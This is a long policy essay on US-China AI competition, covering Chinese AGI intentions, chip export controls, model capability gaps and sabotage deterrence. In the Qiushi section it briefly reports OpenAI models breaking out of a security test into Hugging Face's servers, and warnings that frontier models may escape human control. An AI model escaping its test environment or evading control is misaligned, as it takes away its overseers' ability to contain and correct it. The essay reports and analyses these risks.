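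The USCC set out its evidence in the chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). In May 2017 Google's AlphaGo program beat China's best player at the board game Go, and two months later the State Council, China's cabinet, published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2024 the government announced "AI+", an initiative to spread AI through the economy. The state had invested between $150 billion and $200 billion in semiconductors since 2014, and it planned to raise the country's computing power by about half between 2023 and 2025. This is good evidence that Beijing wants a strong AI industry that does not rely on American suppliers, but it does not show that Beijing is trying to build AGI.

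The commission also judged that China was unlikely to catch up at scale in advanced AI chips with current technology, but it still urged haste. Aschenbrenner had urged haste because he thought China could probably make enough of these chips.

Critics noticed the missing evidence on the day the report appeared. In almost 800 pages they found only a handful of references to AGI, all attached to the recommendation. Yet one commissioner, Jacob Helberg, who also advised the chief executive of the defence contractor Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The commission had received classified briefings, so it may have known more than it published, but the briefing topics it listed for Congress, such as Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's overhead surveillance, did not include AI. It also held a hearing on emerging technologies, where a witness from Georgetown University's Center for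 Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) testified. That testimony, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, concentrated on investment trends and commercial development.

The critics also found mistakes that anyone familiar with the field would have caught. The chapter credits OpenAI with a model called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed. ChatGPT is a product that first ran on a model called GPT-3.5. The report also calls OpenAI, a company, "a closed model". It defines AGI as systems at least as good as people in every domain, but also says they would surpass the sharpest minds at every task, so it is unclear what would count as finishing the project.

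One reader replied that such slips hardly matter, since a person can get the details wrong and still be right that AGI would be enormously important. That is fair, but it doesn't support the claim about China. The critics also overstated their case when they treated the commission's failure to find a Chinese AGI programme as convincing evidence that none existed, because nothing in the chapter suggests that the commission looked for one.

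The critics compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, an imagined Soviet lead in nuclear missiles that helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency. The comparison fits in that alarming claims about a rival shaped both debates before anyone had produced good evidence. But the missile gap was a claim about how many missiles the Soviets had, which better intelligence could refute. The commission believed the United States was ahead in models, chips and computing power. The disputed claim was about what Beijing was trying to do, which is much harder to check.

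### What different Chinese actors want

The central government has published the most about its aims. Its AI+ plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer, and concentrates on using AI throughout industry to raise growth and ease the country's demographic problems. On AGI, the Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses. The government has also made no concerted move to centralise computing power, as a state programme to build AGI by scaling up current methods would need to do.

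Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke reached a similar conclusion in The Wire China in 2025. They saw no sign of a Manhattan-type project, and reported that most of China's influential policy advisers thought current methods were probably not enough to reach AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the paper behind much of Transformer's article, so the two accounts are not independent. Both also rely heavily on public documents such as economic plans, where a government would not disclose a secret AGI programme.

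Some support comes from a less sympathetic source, the USCC, which had called for a Manhattan Project. Its March 2026 staff paper, *Two Loops*, argues that China's advantage lies in its factories. Companies there use open models that need relatively little computing power, which generates industrial data that foreign competitors do not have.

CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* covers about 30 organisations working in fields named in the 2017 plan, including brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces. It concludes, by contrast, that China sees this research as moving toward general AI. Chinese institutes have therefore treated general AI as a long-term goal, but their work is spread over many organisations and several methods, unlike a crash programme.

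Company founders are more direct. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and by October 2025 Alibaba was also talking about superintelligence (CSET, *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*, 2025). A year later Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs's LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors, "a very plain idea".

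These companies have much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Transformer that Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and physical machines instead. Chinese scientists disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a general AI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of computing's Turing Award, both think true AGI must be able to act in the physical world.

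Outsiders know less about investors. State "guidance funds" mix public money with private capital to steer investment toward favoured industries, but CSET researchers cited by the commission found that most fall short of their goals because of bureaucracy, poor management and fear of risk. An American podcaster who met leading venture capitalists and technologists in Beijing in 2024 described them as quietly confident that China would not fall far behind in the race to AGI, and mentioned national plans to supply the necessary chips, data centres and power. The account is weak evidence because it named no one and gave few details. Still, it suggests that some wealthy Chinese believe there is a race to AGI, although the published plans do not mention one.

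Local governments mostly subsidise industry. Beijing's city government refunds part of what companies spend on Chinese AI chips and wants the city's computing infrastructure to be self-reliant by 2027. By July 2024, at least 16 local governments had offered companies cheap processing time at large state-run data centres, where officials had pooled scarce advanced chips. These centres are the closest thing to centralised computing in the commission's evidence, but they divide the chips among many users rather than reserving them for one, as a crash programme would.

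### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), published *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* by Qing Yuan (2026). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly becomes more capable, it might develop goals that people did not expect and even threaten human survival.

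jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. *Qiushi* is where the Party explains its thinking to its own members, so its editors are unlikely to have printed the passage carelessly. They also repeated it on 27 November in *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026), on the Qiushi website. Still, an essay in the journal is not a government decision, and jacquesthibs cautions that some may read it as the journal's own view. Some Chinese readers also take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress.

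Party media had been moving toward the subject all year. In January the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, published *Why Is the World Paying Attention to Superintelligence?* (Peng and Zeng, 2026), a conversation between one of its commentators and the AI safety researcher Zeng Yi. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a security test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (Zhong, 2026), a response on *Qiushi*'s website, cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that people lose control of AI completely, along with the doubts of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. Qing Yuan stated the danger without attributing it to foreign experts.

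Qing Yuan's essay calls for red lines, early warning and lasting human control, but it also calls for room for industry to experiment and does not propose slowing down. It suggests that governments first cooperate on less sensitive matters, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, and criticises unnamed countries for imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs. The essay may have had a diplomatic purpose, since it appeared three days before Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Shenzhen. Whether China's leaders share Qing Yuan's fears is part of a wider dispute about how seriously the country takes AI safety.

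The essay also bears on Aschenbrenner's forecast that the Party would race once it took AGI seriously. If the essay reflects the leaders' thinking, they have begun to take AGI seriously, but nobody has shown that they have begun to race. Aschenbrenner would probably not be reassured, because he argued that any government convinced enough to fear AGI would also see what it stood to lose by coming second. Fear could push the leadership toward an agreement or a race, and little in the essay indicates which.

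### Changing intentions and close followers

Beijing's aims could change in less time than it takes to build a data centre. The State Council published a national AI plan two months after the Go defeat, although officials had probably begun drafting it earlier. A much poorer China tested an atomic bomb in 1964 through a national effort called Project 596. Aschenbrenner compared China to Google, which looked far behind OpenAI in late 2022 and was a serious competitor a year and a half later. For ordinary economic reasons, China is also building much of what an AGI programme would need, including chip factories and a network of data centres in its western provinces, where energy is cheap. If leaders could redirect all this within a year or so, the absence of a programme today is only modestly reassuring.

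But this reply would make any country with enough chips and electricity a suspect, whatever its government had decided. Planning for the worst also has a drawback, because Washington's actions influence Beijing's decisions. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Yu's *Existential Risk and Frontier AI Research* (2026), an August column on the Chinese news site Sina, summarised Aschenbrenner's essay, including its picture of a technological contest between states, so Chinese officials can read in their own language that influential Americans expect such a contest.

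American pressure might also push Chinese companies in a different direction. According to Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, Fudan's Cai Cuihong told the Chinese news site Guancha that Chinese developers are trying to catch up with America's closed models, which users cannot download. Cai predicted that heavier pressure on them would turn this effort into a contest over a worldwide ecosystem of open models.

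A country that is only trying to catch up can still make the leader hurry. DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day in January 2025 that Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that R1 showed how competitive the race was and that Trump had been right to revoke an order that "hamstrung American AI companies". R1 became an argument against regulation whether or not DeepSeek meant to influence American policy. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, too, the leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks, whatever the follower's motives.

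How much America should worry about a Chinese AI company depends on whether that company could overtake it. If the company advances mainly by learning from American models, an American pause would soon slow it down too. If it can advance without them, America could lose its lead by pausing. Which is true depends on the size of the capability gap and the skill of Chinese engineers, and a founder's stated wish to build AGI is little evidence of either. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue that American companies are mostly racing one another and using China as a justification. If so, they would keep racing even if Beijing were proven to have no interest in AGI, though they would have one less excuse for haste.

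### Why the question needs splitting

The question of whether China is racing to build AGI has no single answer, because the people who would have to race want different things. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that Chinese policy does not all come from Xi Jinping, and that the state constrains and prods companies without fully controlling them. A founder may want AGI but lack the chips for it, while a ministry may want better robots in factories and a city may want to attract a chip company.

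"Racing" is just as vague. It could mean wanting AGI, believing it is near, spending enough to get there first, or accepting serious danger to win. Several founders clearly want AGI, and some talk as if it is near. There is much less evidence that anyone in China is spending enough to get there first, and almost none in the published documents that Chinese leaders would accept serious danger to win.

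Chinese analysts can misread the United States in the same way. One who read only the commission's report would conclude that the United States had made AGI a national goal. Yet Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea that AGI is imminent "a distraction".

Narrower questions are easier to answer. A semiconductor analyst could check whether a single project has priority access to China's advanced chips. Someone who follows elite politics could ask whether Xi's advisers have changed their minds about how soon AGI will arrive, and a specialist in Chinese regulation could judge whether a ministry would restrain a company that came close to building it. The chip project would probably be the easiest for outsiders to spot, because large data centres are hard to hide and companies denied chips would complain.

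### Which policies depend on the claim

The technical facts alone suggest that China is a capable competitor to the United States, with enough industry to make a serious attempt at AGI if it chose to. Someone who knows China would also know that its central government has so far put industrial use of AI first and that nobody has found a state crash programme to build AGI. Whether this changes what Washington should do depends on the policy being considered.

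Whether China is racing to build AGI matters most for a crash programme like the one the commission proposed. If no rival state is racing, the programme lacks the main argument for its expense and haste but still risks losing control of the AI. Even if Beijing were racing, the proposal would need a plan for keeping the resulting AI under control.

The case for an agreement on mutual limits also depends on whether the claim is true. In the earlier example, the limit is a better choice than racing once the chance of Chinese compliance exceeds 50%. If the Chinese government is already committed to winning, the chance is probably well below that. If it is undecided, the chance might be above 50%, or diplomats might be able to raise it that far. Washington would then also have a reason to make its offer soon, before China has spent heavily on its own programme.

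The case for protecting model weights does not depend on whether China is racing to build AGI. Aschenbrenner names North Korea and Iran as possible thieves, and notes that ordinary cybercriminals have already stolen chip designs from Nvidia. The case for light safety rules does not depend on it either. Astral Codex Ten explains that the best-known American bills require the largest AI companies to disclose, among other things, the internal documents that set out what their models may and may not do. Complying takes little time, even in a close race. Opponents of an earlier Californian bill, which would have required safety testing, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Their argument would be more persuasive against a rule that delayed new models by many months, and the strength and intentions of Chinese developers would matter in judging such a rule.

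One reason for export controls on chips is to stop China from building AGI first, which is less urgent if Beijing is not trying to. But the commission also wanted to slow China's military use of AI in drones and battlefield decision-making, which does not require AGI. If China's main advantage comes from using AI in its factories, as *Two Loops* suggests, limiting the chips that train the largest models may do little to reduce it.

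## Chip export controls and Beijing's response

Washington has restricted AI chip sales to China since 2022, so there are four years of results to compare with the forecasts. Some forecasts were about engineering, such as how good Chinese chips would be, and others were about what Chinese companies and officials would do.

### The argument from compute

Developers improve their models largely by using more compute, and nearly all of it comes from a short chain of companies. Nvidia designs most of the chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can build, and three companies in South Korea and the United States supply almost all of the fast memory used alongside the processor. A few friendly governments can therefore decide who gets the best chips. A chip factory is also much harder to pass on to a rival than a secret algorithm, which someone could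 explain over the phone. A rival without the chips can be expected to train smaller models, run fewer experiments and fall behind, regardless of its leaders' intentions.

The argument could fail if the rival learned to train good models with less compute, or to make its own chips. It could also fail if the rival hoarded chips before a ban, smuggled them, or rented time on chips in another country. Engineers can estimate the first two possibilities, but the others depend mainly on how companies and governments behave.

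Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. They also report that the amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total grew at the same rate, a sevenfold difference would equal a little over two years of growth. Chinese models are much less than two years behind, so either compute matters less than this calculation implies or China has access to more of it than the chips counted on its soil provide.

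### What Washington restricted

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, announced the first broad rules on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced AI chips, supercomputers and the equipment for making advanced chips, including processors at 14 or 16 nanometres and below. They also stopped Americans from helping certain Chinese chip factories without a licence. The Bureau's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* lists weapons, military decision-making and surveillance as reasons for the rules, but not loss of control of AI. People who support the controls to reduce catastrophic risk are therefore supporting a policy that officials designed for other purposes.

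| Date | What Washington did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted top AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Nvidia designed the A800 and H800, with slower links between chips, to stay within the limits |
| October 2023 | Switched the main test from link speed to processing power | China lost the A800 and H800, and Nvidia designed the much weaker H20 |
| December 2024 | Restricted fast memory and more equipment | Chinese chip designers lost most legal supplies of foreign fast memory |
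| January to May 2025 | Biden's officials issued a worldwide licensing system, which Trump's officials withdrew | It never came into force |
| April to July 2025 | Halted H20 sales, then allowed them again | Beijing discouraged companies from buying |
| January 2026 | Agreed to consider sales of the stronger H200 | Very few chips arrived before August |
| November 2026 | Tightened rules on renting chips through other countries | Too early to tell |

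The US halted H20 chip sales to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. JD Supra, a legal news site, reported that in December 2025 President Trump offered China the more powerful H200 in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security carried this out in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which ended the presumption that it would refuse such sales. The bureau now reviews applications case by case if the chip scores below 21,000 on an official measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its arithmetic. The H200 scores about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's score.

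Under the rule, exporters must show that American customers won't have to wait longer for their chips, and shipments of a product to China cannot exceed half of its American shipments. An independent American laboratory has to test samples, and the buyer has to screen out unauthorised remote users. None of the conditions concerns the safety of the models that the buyer will train. Washington gave up one of its stronger bargaining positions for a share of the revenue, without asking for any commitment on AI risk. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in its announcement that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

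### Forecasts about engineering

The forecast that China would struggle to match American chips has held up well. Chinese factories can't buy ASML's best machines, which print the finest patterns, so they fit fewer transistors onto each chip. According to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), the 2026 flagship chip from Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, has about half the computing speed of Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, and a seventh of the speed of Nvidia's B300. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips this year and Nvidia about 6 million. With fewer and slower chips, Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia, and they think it will still be about four years behind in 2030.

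Chinese chipmakers still made progress under the controls. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's most advanced contract chipmaker, although the 2022 rules were meant to keep Chinese factories from advancing beyond 14 nanometres. SMIC used older machines, and many of the chips were defective. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the usable share of Huawei's 910C chips, its best AI chips at the time, had risen in a year from 20% to nearly 40%.

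Forecasts of Huawei's output were much less accurate. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) cites estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips and 600,000 of the older 910B by the end of March 2026. Huawei began shipping the 910C in large numbers only in 2025. Even if it sold a third of the 910Cs outside that year, the remaining 600,000 or so would be about three times Kessler's maximum.

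Kessler was talking about production and Epoch AI was estimating sales, which explains part of the difference. Dies made in Taiwan probably explain much of the rest. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that officials believed TSMC had unknowingly made more than two million processor dies for Huawei, which ordered them through intermediaries. A 910C uses two dies, so that would be enough for up to a million chips. An engineer could have worked out SMIC's capacity correctly and still badly underestimated the number of Huawei chips, because Chinese factories hadn't made these dies.

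Estimates of how efficiently Chinese companies could train models also needed revising. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips for 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta had used 30.8 million chip-hours on H100s, which calculate at the same speed, to train the largest version of Llama 3.1. V3 performed about as well or better with one-eleventh of the chip-hours. Part of the reduction came from using only a fraction of the network for each word and storing numbers at lower precision, and DeepSeek's engineers programmed around the H800's slow links between chips.

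The result showed that the controls left more room for clever engineering than many people in Washington had assumed, but not that compute had stopped mattering. DeepSeek's figure excluded earlier experiments, and the company had bought its H800s while they were legal. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. American developers can also copy efficient methods and apply them to many more chips.

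### How far behind Chinese models are

The best models with downloadable weights are Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models is a common stand-in for the gap between China and the United States. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open model with the first publicly available closed model that had scored as well on a broad index of abilities. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

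Epoch AI's October estimate of the gap in cybersecurity was twice as long, at six to seven months. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open model was then GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Some models' scores are based on only a few tests.

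The two figures differ partly because they come from different months. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, after Epoch AI had made its comparison. Kimi's gap was only 64 days at release, but the gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

Chinese models also seem to be further behind in cybersecurity than in general ability. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months on its general index between January and May 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on separate cybersecurity tests, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Planners should therefore use AISI's estimate for Chinese hacking and Epoch's for general competition.

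The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so private tests are probably better evidence of real ability, though they are harder for outsiders to check. All these comparisons leave out models that companies have not released, and Chinese companies keep some of their best models closed.

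On nearly every measure, the gap is shorter than the one to two years that Scott Alexander estimated from America's lead in compute. A lead in chips takes time to become a lead in models, and American companies use many of their chips to serve customers. Chinese developers also learn from American models, sometimes by training on their answers, a practice called distillation. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that tighter controls and a crackdown on distillation may widen the gap to as much as nine months. If so, it will be hard to tell which contributed more.

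### Forecasts about Chinese behaviour

Critics of the 2022 rules warned that Beijing would respond by spending more on its own chip industry, and it did, though it was already spending heavily. A state semiconductor fund set up in 2014 raised a third round of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in May 2024, its largest so far. Chinese leaders had been calling for self-reliance in chips for years, so the controls probably accelerated an existing plan. Nobody can measure how much Beijing would have spent without them, but a specialist in Chinese industrial policy would have a better guess than an engineer.

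Stockpiling was easier to foresee, because any company would buy early if it expected a ban. Chinese internet companies ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips in 2023, according to the Financial Times, before Washington closed the A800 loophole. In the first quarter of 2024, China accounted for 49% of ASML's machine sales. Months of rumours preceded each new rule and gave buyers time to stock up.

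Smuggling has been substantial, but its size is uncertain. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China through Malaysia.

Chinese companies can legally train models on American chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, because the older export rules covered shipping chips but not using them remotely. ServerNews, a Russian technology site, reports that the South China Morning Post put this rented capacity at the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Huawei is expected to make 1.5 million chips this year, equivalent to roughly 0.75 million to 1.1 million H100s, depending on the type of arithmetic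 the chips perform. Chinese developers may therefore be renting about as much foreign compute as Huawei makes in a year, which would help explain why their models are closer to the frontier than you would expect from the number of chips in China.

In mid-November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to stop companies from getting around the controls through data centres in third countries (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). According to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, data centres abroad that serve Chinese customers must now identify who is using them, and sellers need more licences to ship chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

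This rule's history also shows why it helps to know how Washington works. Officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, although the Commerce Department issued it. A week earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that Commerce was late to restrict sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. Kessler, whose bureau enforces the controls, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales to China faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. An analyst who read only the regulations would have expected stricter enforcement than happened.

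### The chips that Beijing discouraged

Nvidia sold far fewer H20s than expected after Washington allowed sales to China again in July 2025. Chinese companies were keen to buy the chip. It is slow at calculation, but its fast memory makes it good at running trained models, and it works with Nvidia's software, which Chinese engineers already knew. In August, Nvidia told investors it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in its next quarter if political problems eased, but it sold only about $50 million that quarter.

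On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained hidden ways to track or disable it, which Nvidia denied. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, an idea also popular among compute governance researchers. Over the next few weeks Chinese officials asked companies to justify buying H20s when domestic chips were available. The Financial Times reported that in September the regulator told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China.

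Lutnick had said on television that Washington wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology, and that China was getting only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. The Financial Times reported that some senior Chinese officials found the remarks insulting and that this helped prompt the crackdown. But officials already had a longer-term reason to act, because Chinese chip designers needed customers, and customers would keep choosing Nvidia if they could.

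Beijing was also slow to accept the H200. In December 2025, days after Trump offered the chip, his adviser David Sacks said that China was "rejecting" it (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). By July Washington had licensed more buyers, but *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible and noted scrutiny from both governments. Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

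In August China let in the first H200 deliveries for ByteDance and Tencent, deciding case by case. Washington had licensed each company to buy up to about 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's family to China in its third quarter, almost 50 times its H20 sales a year earlier, and then stopped shipping them. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips, with about as much computing power as Cottier and Bye estimate for Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres.

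It is unclear whether the halt reflects another Chinese refusal, because Nvidia announced it the day after Washington issued the rule on renting, and days after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned following scrutiny of his links to a former head of Megaspeed.

### Who could have foreseen it

People who followed Chinese regulators had good reason to expect the 2025 episode, based on information that was public before Washington reversed its H20 ban. In 2023 the internet regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products from Micron, an American memory maker. By September 2024 reporters had learned that officials were privately advising companies to avoid the H20. This informal guidance stopped short of a ban because Beijing did not want to handicap its own AI companies. In March 2025 the Financial Times reported that new Chinese energy-efficiency rules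 could keep the H20 out of data centres.

That is some evidence, but not proof, that specialists foresaw it, because they warned that pressure was possible without forecasting how strong it would be. The informal guidance of 2024 had little visible effect, since companies kept buying H20s in large numbers until Washington stopped them. A specialist who had extrapolated from it would have expected another mild campaign. The later relaxation would also have been hard to predict. Beijing seems to have adjusted the flow of chips as its own supply and the needs of its AI companies changed, and it did not settle on either buying or refusing.

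A purely technical analysis would have done worse. It could have shown that the H20 was attractive to buyers and, by estimating Huawei's output, that Beijing had some alternative to offer them, but not that officials would make companies accept a less convenient chip. Nvidia knew its customers' demand better than any outside analyst, and its figure was still at least 40 times too high, even though Nvidia had made it conditional on politics.

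Whether Beijing's response mattered for policy depends on why someone wanted to sell or withhold chips. Sacks and other supporters of sales argued that American chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take revenue from Huawei. That plan needs Beijing's cooperation, so knowing that officials were likely to limit purchases should have considerably weakened the case for it. For people who wanted China to have less compute, the refusal partly achieved their goal. It gave them no reason to lift the controls, but it did give them some reason to put less effort into arguing over the H20 and more into addressing rented chips and smuggling.

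### Whether controls reduce the risk of catastrophe

Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, made the best-known argument for chip export controls in an essay published after DeepSeek's success in January 2025. He expected that building AI better than almost all people at almost everything would take millions of chips and would probably happen by 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, it and the United States would both have such AI, and China might devote more of its effort to military uses. If it could not, the United States and its allies might be the only ones with such AI, at least temporarily, and might turn that into a lasting lead.

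A lead could also allow time for more safety work, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but a government has to make its companies use the time that way. If American developers are mainly racing one another, as Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue, slowing China would not make them more careful. American companies have continued to release models quickly while the controls have been in force.

Opponents fear that the controls make a later agreement harder to reach. The controls strengthen Chinese suspicions that American talk of AI safety is a cover for holding China back, and in a *Qiushi* essay, Qing Yuan complained about export controls in the same passage that called for cooperation. The controls may also make an agreement harder to check. Washington can ask Nvidia where its chips went, and under the January rule a licensed buyer has to list its remote users in China. Washington has no such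 information about Huawei's chips. Satellite images can supply some of it. Cottier and Bye estimated Horinger's capacity by counting the cooling units on its buildings, but their range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents is too wide to enforce a precise limit.

The events of 2025 count against part of this objection. Washington relaxed the controls and Beijing responded by protecting its own chipmakers, so selling China more chips would probably not have persuaded Beijing to give up on self-reliance by then. The original controls in 2022 may still have hardened its position. Someone who had followed Chinese industrial policy since 2014 would be well placed to judge whether they did, but could not observe what Beijing would have done without the controls.

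People who agree about the engineering can still disagree about the controls, as the earlier example of choosing between racing and a mutual limit shows. Racing was worth 70, and the limit was worth 90 if China complied and 50 if it cheated. Suppose that controls raise the value of racing to 72 by increasing America's lead, but lower the chance that China would comply by ten percentage points. If that chance was 40% without controls, officials would have raced anyway, so they gain 2. If it was 60%, officials would have chosen the limit, worth 74. Controls reduce the limit's value to 70, so officials race for 72 and lose 2. With these numbers, controls do harm whenever the chance of compliance without them is above 55%.

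Technical analysts can estimate how much the controls increase America's lead, although the short gap between American and Chinese models suggests that they have tended to overestimate it. Judging how likely China was to comply with an agreement, and how much the controls reduce that chance, requires knowledge of Beijing. People who hope for an agreement need to make these judgments before supporting the controls, while those who are sure that none is possible do not. Those who hope for one also have the most reason to look for controls that Chinese officials would see as narrow, such as limits on the largest training clusters, and for an offer to relax them in return for safety commitments.

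## Sabotage threats and stolen model weights

Washington uses export controls to lengthen America's lead in AI, but a rival's intelligence service could erase that lead by stealing American models or damaging American data centres. Many strategists want American developers to guard their model weights better. Another proposal would use the threat of such damage to try to keep both governments from racing to superintelligence.

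### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang. They argued that the United States and China were heading for a standoff that they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which any nuclear attack would have brought a devastating reply. That September, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restated the argument and answered its critics. It runs as follows:

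1. A state that alone had superintelligence could invent weapons faster than anyone else, perhaps including some that defeat nuclear arsenals. If it lost control of the AI, its rivals would be in danger too.
2. The likeliest route there is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. This could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one.
3. No government could rely on a rival's promise not to exploit such an advantage.
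4. Governments would therefore disrupt a rival's project before it succeeded, beginning with covert interference and cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres.
5. Since each government would expect this, none would make an open bid for dominance.

Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend that governments manage this standoff by agreeing on a ladder of increasingly severe responses, discussing red lines (the acts that would trigger an attack), letting inspectors in, and building data centres away from cities. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates the prediction that such a standoff will arise from the advice to encourage it. Someone could accept that China would sabotage American projects and still conclude that America should make those projects harder to attack.

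### What would have to be true

The plan works only if each government can track the other's progress, can repeatedly do enough damage, and knows which acts would provoke an attack. Retaliation also has to stay limited.

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments could see enough of a rival's AI progress. Spies can track chips and data centres, but progress also comes from new algorithms, model designs and ways of using data, which leave fewer traces. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. A government might mistake a stockpile of chips for a superintelligence project when the rival was only building a national cloud service, or it might miss a real project. Even chips are hard to count from abroad, as Kessler's low estimate of Huawei's output showed.

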